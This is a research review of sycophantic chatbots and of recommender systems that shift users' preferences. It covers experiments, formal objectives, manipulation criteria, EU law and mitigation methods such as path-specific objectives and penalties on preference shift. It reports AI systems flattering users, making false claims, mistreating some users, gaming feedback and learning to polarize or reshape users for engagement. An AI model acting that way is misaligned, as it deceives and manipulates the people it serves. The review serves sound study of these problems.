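*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers set some chatbots to endorse users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and others to disapprove.

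People who talked to the endorsing chatbot felt 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its replies as better, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Cheng and colleagues argue that this gives developers little reason to reduce flattery. The study measured intentions right after one conversation, so it doesn't show whether people came back or grew more dependent.

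It also lacked a neutral comparison, because participants tended to interpret "neutral" replies as approval, so the differences could come partly from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, avoided this problem by including people who made their decisions without a chatbot. Their 1,500 participants each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as choosing investments, forecasting share prices and dividing money with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Some then consulted an ordinary chatbot, some consulted one instructed to be more sycophantic, and the rest consulted none.

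The ordinary chatbot was also sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, but it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82.3% had predicted that it would move them further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery, and accuracy did improve on the tasks with a correct answer. The more sycophantic chatbot reduced this moderating effect, but still didn't make choices significantly more polarized than they were without a chatbot.

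In both studies, more flattery moved people towards what they already thought. The studies' overall results differ partly because they use different comparisons, and perhaps because facts can do less to correct someone's view of their own quarrel than their view of an investment. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues in which standard chatbots had no effect on attitudes to four divisive political issues, though chatbots designed to agree or disagree more strongly sometimes changed them.

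The incentive to flatter may also have a limit. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may prefer endorsement to disapproval without wanting unlimited endorsement. A chatbot trained on their ratings would then flatter them only up to a point, unless it learned to go further with just the users who wanted more.

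Chatbots can also affect people's confidence. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. Among those helped by an ordinary GPT model, confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first and third rounds. The paper's mathematical analysis shows how true examples can mislead. Suppose the rule is "any increasing sequence" and someone guesses "even numbers in increasing order". If a chatbot offers 4, 8, 10, which fits both, the person grows more confident without getting closer to the rule. The sequence 3, 7, 12 fits the rule but not the guess, so it would show that the guess was too narrow. Random sequences that fitted the true rule helped people more than the sycophantic ones did. Higher confidence isn't always a bad sign, though. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment,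 it rose along with accuracy.

### How deployed models are tested

OpenAI says that before the April 2025 release it had no launch test for sycophancy. It promised to add one, and to block future launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality even when A/B tests look good. Researchers also test public models for sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models thousands of requests for advice and counted how often the models endorsed the user's actions. Some requests were posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with these writers in 51% of cases on average. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy in newer models.

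These tests mostly measure average behaviour, so they would miss a model that mistreats 2% of its users. A better method would be to compare a model's replies to two users who differ only in their character traits, as Williams and colleagues do. A company could do this with conversations from its own training data, where cues that set off the harmful behaviour are most likely to appear, while an outside tester would have to guess the cues.

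### What carries over to feeds

A chatbot writes its own messages, so it can falsely claim that a booking succeeded, answer a user's objection or praise a particular decision. A feed selects from posts that others have made, so it can do these things only if a suitable post exists. El and Zou's results are therefore more relevant to the people and programs that write posts than to the ranking model.

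But selection and timing can be powerful by themselves. In Dezfouli and colleagues' games with squares and shapes, the adversaries couldn't write anything to the players. One distributed a fixed number of rewards and the other rearranged a fixed set of shapes, much as a feed arranges existing posts. The misleading examples in Batista and Griffiths's study were also true, but were selected to fit what the person already believed. A feed can select news stories the same way, though in Liu and colleagues' experiments a more slanted selection of videos barely changed people's attitudes.

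Targeting probably carries over most easily to recommenders, because they already personalize what they show. An ordinary ranker that optimizes only for the next click can exploit gullible people without identifying them as gullible, as long as patterns in their histories predict clicks on miracle cures or gambling tips. The chatbot experiments make this kind of exploitation more plausible than plan B, since their clearest results came from single-turn conversations. However, the simulated users rated replies far more consistently than real people click, and delayed responses from a small group would be even harder for a recommender to learn from.

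## When is a changed preference a harm?

A chatbot that encourages someone to take drugs is doing harm, even if that person rates its advice highly. A feed that has given someone a new interest in politics or chess is harder to judge. The person now enjoys the recommendations because the feed changed their preferences, but they might have objected to that change beforehand. To judge the change, one has to decide which preferences to use as the standard.

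Whether the preference change in the ten-item example is a harm depends on the standard used to judge it. Suppose the click probabilities measure how much the user values each item, which is a generous assumption. The user originally values familiar items at 0.5 and new ones at 0.3. Under plan B, the user comes to value new items at 0.8 after seeing three of them.

| Standard | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
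| The user's original preferences | 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 | 10 × 0.3 = 3.0 |
| The preferences held at each moment | 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 | 3 × 0.3 + 7 × 0.8 = 6.5 |
| The preferences held at the end | 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 | 10 × 0.8 = 8.0 |

Plan A wins by the first standard and plan B by the other two. Plan B scores highest by the final preferences because the user, looking back, also values the three items they didn't much like at the time. A platform that counts clicks uses the standard in the middle row, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

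### Decision problems in which the reward changes

Carroll and colleagues built a formal framework for this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, the 2024 paper that contains the clickbait example. The standard model in reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, has a single fixed reward function. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) adds a set of "cognitive states", written θ. A cognitive state includes everything that affects how a person evaluates what happens, such as beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Each has its own reward function R_θ, and the system's action a_t can change both the outside world s and the person:

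P(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t).

The same event can now earn several rewards, and the framework has no rule for which one counts. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. The ten-item example is ambiguous because showing only familiar items is best under the original taste, while showing only new ones is best under the acquired taste.

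In the paper's main example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob values the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further exposure at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, a system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur gets a higher total from three exposures (+100) than from doing nothing.

Most people would side with the original Bob. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same mathematical structure. If the system encouraged a child to practise the piano, and the child hated it at first but came to love it, many people would side with the later self. Even designers who know the reward functions perfectly can't determine from them alone whose judgement a system should follow.

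### Eight objectives and their costs

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those held at each step | Rewards changing people so that later rewards are higher |
| Final reward | Those held at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to the change |
| Initial reward | Those held at the start | Can lock people into old preferences or make them miserable |
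| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Rules out helping people to improve on that path, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at each step, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | May leave the system with almost nothing it can do |
| Myopic reward | Those held now, for the next step only | Can still reward influence, as with clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
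| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose the set, and serving it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | All the sets the person could come to have | May permit only inaction |

ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") accepts a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reachable reward function. Among the policies that pass, it picks one whose score can't be raised under one reward function without lowering it under another. If plan A stands in for doing nothing, plan B fails the comparison with doing nothing, because it scores 3.0 under the original preferences and plan A scores 5.0.

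Six of the eight objectives can reward influence that people may not want. The other two are constrained real-time reward, which rules out all influence, and ParetoUD, which allows influence only if every possible version of the person agrees. Recommenders based on reinforcement learning most closely match the real-time reward objective. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles the final reward objective, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

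A system that maximizes initial reward, which counts only the user's old preferences, can still have an incentive to change them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as one would make him hate it. A system that serves his original ambition therefore changes his preferences by pushing him into poetry, and it keeps him there even though he now values each step at −10.

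These small examples show that each objective can go wrong, but not how often they would in a real feed, where many recommendations barely change anyone's preferences. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people often help friends in acceptable ways without a theory of which version of the friend's preferences to follow.

### Judging how the change came about

Another approach is to judge the method of influence and treat a preference change as suspect if manipulation caused it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier definitions of manipulation and finds that they depend on four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

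One example is a recommender that nudges people into a long video series. Viewers keep watching because they don't want to waste the hours they have already spent, even if they no longer enjoy the series. The recommender has an incentive to do this if the extra viewing raises its reward. But an incentive isn't enough for manipulation, since the system may never act on it. It isn't necessary either, because an untrained system could manipulate someone by chance.

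Intent separates such accidents from a consistent pattern. Under the 2023 paper's definition, a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. A recommender that shows the first episode only because people click on it today may have no intent to trap them, while one that shows it because doing so leads them to watch the tenth does.

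Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Users generally know that a feed is personalized, but not whether a particular run of videos is there because it will change their tastes. Even the engineers may not know. Asking users whether they are aware of the influence is unreliable, because the question itself can prompt a yes. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They classify influence that people know about as persuasion if people accept it and coercion if they don't.

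Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that people can be manipulated even when they are aware of the manipulation and understand how it works. Feeds give some support to this view. Someone who knows exactly why the next video starts automatically may still stay up watching until two in the morning, and "coercion" seems the wrong word for that.

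One definition in the 2023 paper says that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it, but this brings back the original problem, because "better off" again needs a standard. Some researchers avoid the question by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that a system that chooses the order of maths exercises would then count as manipulation, even though such a system is useful only if it changes what students believe.

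The political shift that Gauthier and colleagues measured on X is hard to classify by these criteria. Users probably didn't know how the algorithm was affecting their views, so the influence was at least partly covert. But the experiment didn't establish an incentive or intent, and a conservative shift is a harm only if one objects to the new opinions or to how users acquired them. The shift is therefore not yet evidence of manipulation in the sense of the 2023 paper.

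### Can a system without intentions manipulate anyone?

Many philosophers define manipulation as intentional, which seems to rule out software. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) replies that the designer supplies both the incentive and the intention. A company can build in a reward for keeping users engaged, and its stated purpose for the app can be evidence of what it intends. The paper concedes that the question is more complicated when a system acts independently of its designers, which is the case Russell describes.

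A second reply defines intent by behaviour. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, favour the definition based on reasoning or planning because it doesn't require a system to think as people do. They also describe four conditions for saying that a system aims at an outcome. The system must have had other options, be able to recognize the outcome, predict that its action will cause it, and benefit from it.

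Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender meets at least two of these conditions. It could have shown other items, and polarizing its users increased its reward. Its data included users' clicks but not the change in their tastes. The condition about prediction is the hardest to apply, because Q-learning does not explicitly predict how the user will change.

A test described by Carroll and colleagues counts something as an agent if it would adapt its policy when its actions affected the world differently. Applying the test does not require looking for a forecast. Kasirzadeh and Evans make a similar comparison between the policy a recommender learned and the one it would have learned if users' tastes were fixed. If the two policies differ, there is a good case that the recommender acts on its influence over tastes, whether or not it has anything like a mind.

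The philosopher Marcia Baron offers a third option, which the 2023 paper also discusses. She argues that someone can manipulate others without being aware of any intention to do so, if they have an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. Baron was writing about people, but her account fits a company that tests thousands of changes for their effect on engagement and never checks how else they affect users.

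The behavioural test and Baron's account can both be right, because the test helps to establish what training selected and the account helps to decide whom to blame. If we dropped intent altogether, a recommender that happened to show a harmful sequence once while trying items at random would count as a manipulator, which would be odd.

### More engagement and less welfare with the same preferences

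A feed can also make people worse off without changing what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have wanted the host to take the bowl away. Refilling it would have been fine if it had contained salad.

In their model, each user has two decision-makers, an impulsive "system 1" and a "system 2" that thinks ahead. After each item, there is a probability p that system 1 makes the user go straight on to the next one. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether the user stays. After each item there is also a probability 1 − q that system 2 stops getting any value from further items. For every item watched, the user gives up W, the value of what they could have been doing instead.

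Under these assumptions, the average visit lasts

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

items. The first term counts the items the user wants, and the second counts those they watch after they have had enough. If each wanted item has an average value of v, the visit is worth (v − W)/(1 − q) − Wp/(1 − p) to system 2. The table uses invented values, with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Platform | q | p | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
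|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Content becomes harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Content stays interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0.5 | 9 | 7 |

A product test that measured visit length would rate the last two versions equally, although one is much worse for the user than the starting point and the other much better. If p rose to 0.9 with q at 0.8, a visit would last 14 items and be worth −4. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, so a user who foresaw this would stay away. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly quit.

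In the model, users' values never change. The platform tries to make users happy but mistakenly infers what they want from what they do. Offering users a fixed menu after such a feed could reveal a change in taste, but it would miss this harm.

Some evidence suggests that people want to use their phones less than they do. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, describes an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that let people set screen-time limits they couldn't easily override. Although they weren't paid to, 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. The experiment reduced screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

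Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the user's actual ones, making them what Carroll and colleagues call a privileged reward. That is often sensible, but system 2, the part of a person that makes plans, can be wrong too. Someone who regrets an evening of comedy because they think they should have been working may be too hard on themselves.

### What people want to want

Ashton and Franklin propose finding out people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, enjoys a film but wishes they didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so a recommender that changed his taste in this way would benefit him. People also have preferences about how their tastes change, and may welcome a change they chose but resent the same change if someone else engineered it.

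On this view, plan B can be good for one user and bad for another even if their click probabilities are identical, because one has always wanted to get into chess and the other hasn't. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender that could predict how an item would change someone should ask them first, much as film classifications warn viewers about what they will see. But to do this, the platform would need a good model of how its recommendations change people, which it would also need in order to change them for profit.

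Ashton and Franklin themselves raise the serious objection that a recommender could change users' meta-preferences first and then get permission for everything else. They don't know how easy this would be. They argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, since passing a fast-food restaurant may change what people want for lunch but not their wish to be healthy. Still, they accept that a major experience such as chronic illness can change meta-preferences, and a feed that someone opens every day for years gives a recommender many chances to influence them.

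Asking people how they want their preferences to change has problems whether the platform asks before or after the change. If it records these meta-preferences at the start and never updates them, it locks users in, as initial reward can. If it asks afterwards whether they approve of the change, the changed person is the one who answers, which is also the weakness of final reward. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month, but note that some of these wishes conflict directly with platforms' interests.

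### Authenticity

Brown argues that recommenders affect people's capacity to be their authentic selves, for better and for worse. He identifies two parts of authenticity. The first, taken from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, is acting on desires that one endorses on reflection. The second is understanding oneself well enough to know what those desires are.

Brown thinks current feeds do badly on the first part because they rely on behaviour. If someone watches a video for twelve seconds, they may have enjoyed it, hated it, or stopped scrolling to talk to their spouse. Watch time by itself can't distinguish these cases, let alone show whether the person would like to be someone who watches such videos.

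Feeds can help with the second part. Brown cites the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realized that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". If her case is as Brown describes it, a system built to keep her watching helped her understand herself. By his argument, then, a change can be good for someone even if the recommender was rewarded only for engagement. Giving people complete control over their feeds could also have a drawback, since House would probably never have asked for that playlist.

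The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who consult algorithms about their own minds stop making up their minds for themselves. Brown answers that House used the recommendations to ask questions that only she could answer, rather than simply deferring to them.

Brown is more troubled that people can't see why they get the content they get. In one of his invented cases, a progressive Muslim woman called Farah sees a lot of content for conservative Muslims. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and distances herself from her relatives. But the system may have chosen the content because of her neighbourhood. Brown proposes that platforms explain what they mean by "similar users", though he acknowledges that nobody can yet do this well for the most sophisticated recommenders.

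Even a truthful explanation may not be enough. In Dean and Morgenstern's model of drift, a system that wrongly predicts that someone prefers cookery can make the prediction come true by showing them only cookery. It could then truthfully tell the user that they behave like people who love cookery, and the user couldn't tell whether they already had the taste or the feed had produced it. Brown accepts that people partly create their deeper desires, often through conversations with others, so he can't dismiss a desire as inauthentic merely because a feed helped to form it. He would need a further test to distinguish legitimate influences from illegitimate ones.

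### Objective or effect in EU law

European law doesn't treat a changed preference as a harm in itself. The prohibition in Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act concerns subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques used "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people. It has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

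The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* list several conditions that must all hold. Someone must sell, deploy or use an AI system that employs such a technique. The technique must seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

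A regulator doesn't have to prove that a platform meant to distort anyone's behaviour, because an effect is enough. The guidelines also cover systems that learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it, for instance by gaming human feedback during training. But they exempt manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is likely. Whether a feed manipulates users as a by-product or as a learned strategy could therefore matter in law.

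The threshold of significant harm would exclude most changes in taste, including a new love of chess. A feed that fostered addictive use and damaged people's health would more plausibly meet it, since the guidelines count psychological harm that builds up over time. Under the guidelines, regulators normally assess the effect on an average member of the affected group, but they may consider particular individuals when the manipulation is personalized. Without that exception, a system like Williams and colleagues' chatbot, which behaved well with 98% of its users, might fall below the threshold.

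## Can the incentive to change users be removed?

Lawyers and philosophers haven't settled which changes in preference are harmful, so some researchers have looked for safeguards that don't depend on the answer. One strategy is to remove the incentive by not rewarding the recommender, during training, for clicks that come from changing its users. Another is to estimate how much a recommender would change people's preferences and penalize it for those changes. Both have had partial success in simulations.

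### Delicate state

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and open to deliberate manipulation. One of their examples is a person's political beliefs. Designers have no agreed ranking of these beliefs to turn into a reward, and writing one down might be unethical. An asset's price can be delicate for a different reason. A firm may know exactly what price it wants, but the law may forbid its trading program from aiming for that price.

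Leaving users' beliefs out of the reward doesn't stop a recommender from changing them. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the reward was one point per click, regardless of politics, yet the recommender still got clicks by polarizing users.

Removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives random fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and are subject to influences that pull in many directions. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X gives some reason to doubt this, because the algorithm shifted people's political attitudes within seven weeks and there is no evidence that training had selected it for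 doing so.

### Scoring an action as if preferences had followed their default course

An ordinary long-horizon recommender gets credit for every later click that an item helps to produce. Under a path-specific objective, it gets credit only for effects that travel along permitted paths in the causal diagram, and the designers exclude every path through the user's preferences. The score of an action a is the expected value of

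U(π, a, Z_ā).

Here U is the total reward, π is the policy the system expects to follow afterwards, and Z_ā is the course the user's preferences would have taken if the system had chosen a default action ā. The system calculates the total reward from showing item a to someone whose preferences develop as if it had shown the default item.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path takes so long that the ice cream is worth only 1 point. The short path is worth 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary learner pushes the person and takes the short path. With a path-specific objective, the agent calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path. But it checks where the person is before each decision,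 so if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

The ten-item example works the same way. If the default is to show familiar items, the user's original taste continues, so plan B is worth 10 × 0.3 = 3.0 clicks, plan A is worth 5.0, and the recommender picks plan A. If a friend gets the user interested in the new kind of item after the fourth recommendation, the recommender can switch at the fifth, for an expected total of 4 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.8 = 6.8 clicks.

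Everitt and colleagues propose a redesign in which a model of the user's original preferences supplies the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that this model goes out of date unless engineers update it. A recommender that starts from the user's current preferences at each decision partly answers this objection because it stays up to date, but it also benefits from any change it caused by accident. If it shows three new items only to collect data and the user acquires a taste for them, it will keep recommending items like them.

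Designers have to choose the default course of users' preferences. They can simulate how preferences would develop under a policy they trust, use a simple rule for how preferences usually develop, or assume that preferences stay fixed. Farquhar and colleagues consider the trusted policy the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system. Whichever method they use, the incentive returns if the designers' estimate of the default course depends, even indirectly, on the action they are scoring.

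### The recommendation experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service. They treated readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought it acceptable for a service to try to build loyalty by being good.

Farquhar and colleagues applied the objective to population-based training, the outer loop of selection. They scored each recommender with substitute interests instead of the readers' actual interests, which the outer loop would normally use, and tried three versions. The first used the readers' initial interests, the second used the interests they would have developed under random recommendations, and the third assumed that each type of reader's preference for its favourite topic grew slightly at every step.

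Over 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts, with the random-recommendation version marginally ahead. Training took less than 15% longer. In Krueger and colleagues' own results, a recommender might have changed its readers' interests faster simply because it was more accurate. In these runs, the drift slowed with little loss of accuracy, so some of the drift probably did come from the incentive that the outer loop had revealed.

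But the drift didn't stop, because readers in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations changed their interests. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it by making the recommenders more accurate.

The changes in loyalty were about the same with and without the path-specific objective. Farquhar and colleagues intended this, but it means a recommender could still gain by attracting readers who are easy to predict and putting off the rest. The objective removes only the incentives that its designers thought to exclude. If they listed political beliefs as delicate but forgot compulsive habits, the recommender could still gain by fostering such habits.

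The experiment also suggests that if a company's product tests select rankers for long-term engagement, correcting each ranker's own training won't be enough. The company would have to correct the measure it uses to choose which version to launch.

### What an A/B test can't measure

In the simulation, the researchers could set readers' interests to any values they liked and recalculate the score, which a platform can't do with people. Farquhar and colleagues point out that no experiment can identify these path-specific effects unless they occur within a single step.

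Suppose that showing someone a cookery series leads to three extra clicks over the next month. Some come because the person opens the app more often, which the designers are willing to count, and others come because the person has acquired a taste for cookery, which the designers want to leave out. An A/B test measures only the total. Recording how often people open the app doesn't solve the problem, because someone who opens it more often also sees more cookery and may come to like it. The engineers would need to know how much a person would click if they opened the app more often but their tastes developed as if they hadn't, and no experiment can put people in that position.

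Engineers could still estimate the effect by making further assumptions about how people behave. Even a poor estimate would remove the incentive, as long as it didn't depend on the action. But recommendations would get worse, because the system would be optimizing for imaginary users. The exception for single-step effects is of limited use because it mostly covers short-horizon systems, which have the weakest incentive to change users.

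### Drift without the incentive

Removing the incentive may also make very little difference. In Dean and Morgenstern's model of drift, suppose again that a user likes politics slightly more than cookery. A recommender that always assumes the user still has those starting tastes will show politics every time, and the user's interest in cookery will fade exactly as it would without that assumption.

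Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a recommender with no incentive to radicalize anyone could still do so. It would show a person radicalizing content if that were also the content they currently found most interesting. They add that researchers can demonstrate instability with a single example of ordinary behaviour that does harm, but that stability seems hard to prove.

A designer who is worried about such side effects has to measure the change itself, whatever its cause.

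### Learning how preferences respond

The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues proposes that designers estimate the shift before they deploy a recommender. Platforms already have records of the slates they showed and the items people chose. From these, a neural network learns to estimate a user's preferences at the next step. Nobody can check the estimate directly, so the researchers assume a rule that connects preferences to choices and train the network to make the observed choices likely. The rule is

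P(x | s, u) ∝ P(s = x) exp(β x · u),

where P(s = x) is how common item x is in the slate, x · u is its value to the user, and β measures how consistently the user picks what they value. If a slate contains equal numbers of two items, worth 1 and 0 to the user, someone with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time. With β = 4, the figure is 98%.

Designers can then simulate a recommender they haven't launched. They start from a user's real history, let the new recommender pick a slate, have the network predict the user's choice, add this to the history, and repeat. This forecasts how the user's preferences would change. Even without any penalty, a team could compare forecasts for several recommenders and look into any that pushes everyone toward the same preferences.

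Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because they could compare its estimates with the true preferences only in a simulation. They trained the network on 7,500 histories of ten steps each, collected under a mixture of recommenders. Its estimates were almost as good as those from a calculation that was given the exact way users' preferences change, and they were still good when the assumed choice rule was somewhat wrong. The network also predicted roughly how preferences would develop under a recommender that picked items at random. With real users, the histories would need to be varied enough to cover whatever the new recommender might do.

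### A random feed as the natural baseline

People's tastes also change on their own, so a forecast of change doesn't show how much of it the recommender caused. Carroll and colleagues therefore looked for a baseline of "natural" preference shifts. Ideally, it would show how people's preferences would develop if they could see all available content and had full control over what they chose. Nobody can collect such data, so the researchers used the preferences that people would develop with a random recommender as an approximation.

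A random feed has no aim, but it can still change users' tastes, so it isn't equivalent to having no feed. Suppose that in the ten-item example any three new items in a row create the new taste. If half the catalogue were new items, a random recommender would change the tastes of about 51% of users within ten items. If only a tenth were new, it would change fewer than 1%. The baseline therefore depends on the catalogue, which creators fill partly with whatever ranked well in the past.

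Ashton and Franklin call the reasoning behind this approach promising but the execution lacking. They make the same complaint about path-specific objectives, because neither method distinguishes changes a user welcomes from unwelcome ones. As one remedy, they suggest that a recommender show people the tastes it has inferred. Someone whose history suggests a love of 1970s musicals could then say that it was an anomaly.

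### The penalized objective

Carroll and colleagues measure how far a recommender moves people by asking how much its recommendations would be worth to them if they hadn't changed. Let r(u_t) be the value of the chosen items under the user's current preferences, r(u_0) their value under the initial preferences, and r(u_rnd) their value under the natural ones. The two gaps, r(u_t) − r(u_0) and r(u_t) − r(u_rnd), are large when people enjoy what they see only because the recommender has changed them. Subtracting a third of each gap from r(u_t) leaves

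⅓ [r(u_t) + r(u_0) + r(u_rnd)],

so the penalty amounts to giving equal weight to all three sets of preferences. In the ten-item example, if natural preferences are the same as the initial ones, plan A scores 5.0 on each measure, for a sum of 15.0. Plan B scores 6.5 + 3.0 + 3.0 = 12.5 and loses.

The researchers built their simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would act on the incentive to change its users. Preferences are directions on a circle, and all users start near 130°. Users choose most consistently when their preferences are around 270°, with a lesser peak at 80°, and a recommender gets more engagement from consistent users. This builds Russell's claim about predictability into the environment. At each step, users also drift towards preferences they expect the feed to satisfy, while trying to stay reasonably true to their current ones.

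The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated histories, for recommenders that trained directly on these users.

| Training | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
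| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

(Rounding explains the small differences between the sums and their parts.)

Without the penalty, planning ahead raised engagement from 5.71 to 7.49, but only by changing users so that they liked what they were shown. Judged by users' initial preferences, the recommendations had slightly negative value. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept users much closer to both baselines.

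Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but 5.28 is 30% below 7.49 and 8% below the myopic recommender's engagement without a penalty. Platforms that count a 0.2% rise in daily users as a success are unlikely to accept such a loss voluntarily, though this simulation is weak evidence of how large the loss would be on a real platform. The sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05, but the penalized recommender was trained to maximize that sum, so the rise shows that the training worked. It is evidence that users were better off only if one accepts the two baselines.

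A platform can't read its users' true preferences, so it would have to train and check its recommender with the learned model of them. Carroll and colleagues also tested long-horizon recommenders trained this way. The true sum was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it, while the learned model's estimates were 15.15 and 7.17. The estimates ranked the two recommenders correctly, but the estimate for the one trained without the penalty, which a safety check most needs to catch, was more than double its true sum.

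### The penalty's own incentive

Even with the penalty, a recommender can gain by influencing its users. If people's tastes drift away from their initial preferences, they choose fewer of the items those preferences favour, and r(u_0) falls. The recommender therefore has an incentive to prevent this drift. Carroll and colleagues warn that blindly minimizing the distance from initial preferences would produce a system that tries to keep preferences static, and they add natural shifts to the objective partly to counter this.

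The results may reflect this effect. The penalized long-horizon recommender scored higher under users' initial preferences (6.21) than under their preferences at the time (5.28). Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the general point that optimizing for any single set of preferences, initial or not, can create an incentive to influence people.

A path-specific objective gives a recommender no incentive to change people's preferences or to keep them the same, but it does not account for drift. Although a penalty on the estimated preference shift counts both drift and exploitation, it gives the recommender an incentive to manage people's preferences. A designer could combine the two by training with a path-specific objective and using the estimated shift only to decide whether to deploy the result. However, repeatedly rejecting recommenders that fail this check would turn it into another objective.

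### How strong must the penalty be?

Several papers from 2026 analyze penalties with control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that respond to their inputs. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, design a recommender whose objective rewards engagement and penalizes polarization, large departures from an uncontrolled baseline, and large differences between what neighbouring users see. They prove that opinions stay stable if the weights on these terms meet certain conditions. Too much weight on engagement can destabilize opinions. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) examines a similar objective with more penalties and finds that the weights determine whether the design problem has a sensible solution.

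A simplified calculation for one person shows how this can happen. Suppose that a person with opinion x produces engagement worth e x², because stronger opinions in either direction bring more engagement. The penalty is c(x − x₀)², where x₀ is the opinion the person would hold without the recommender. If c is greater than e, the objective is highest at

x = c x₀/(c − e).

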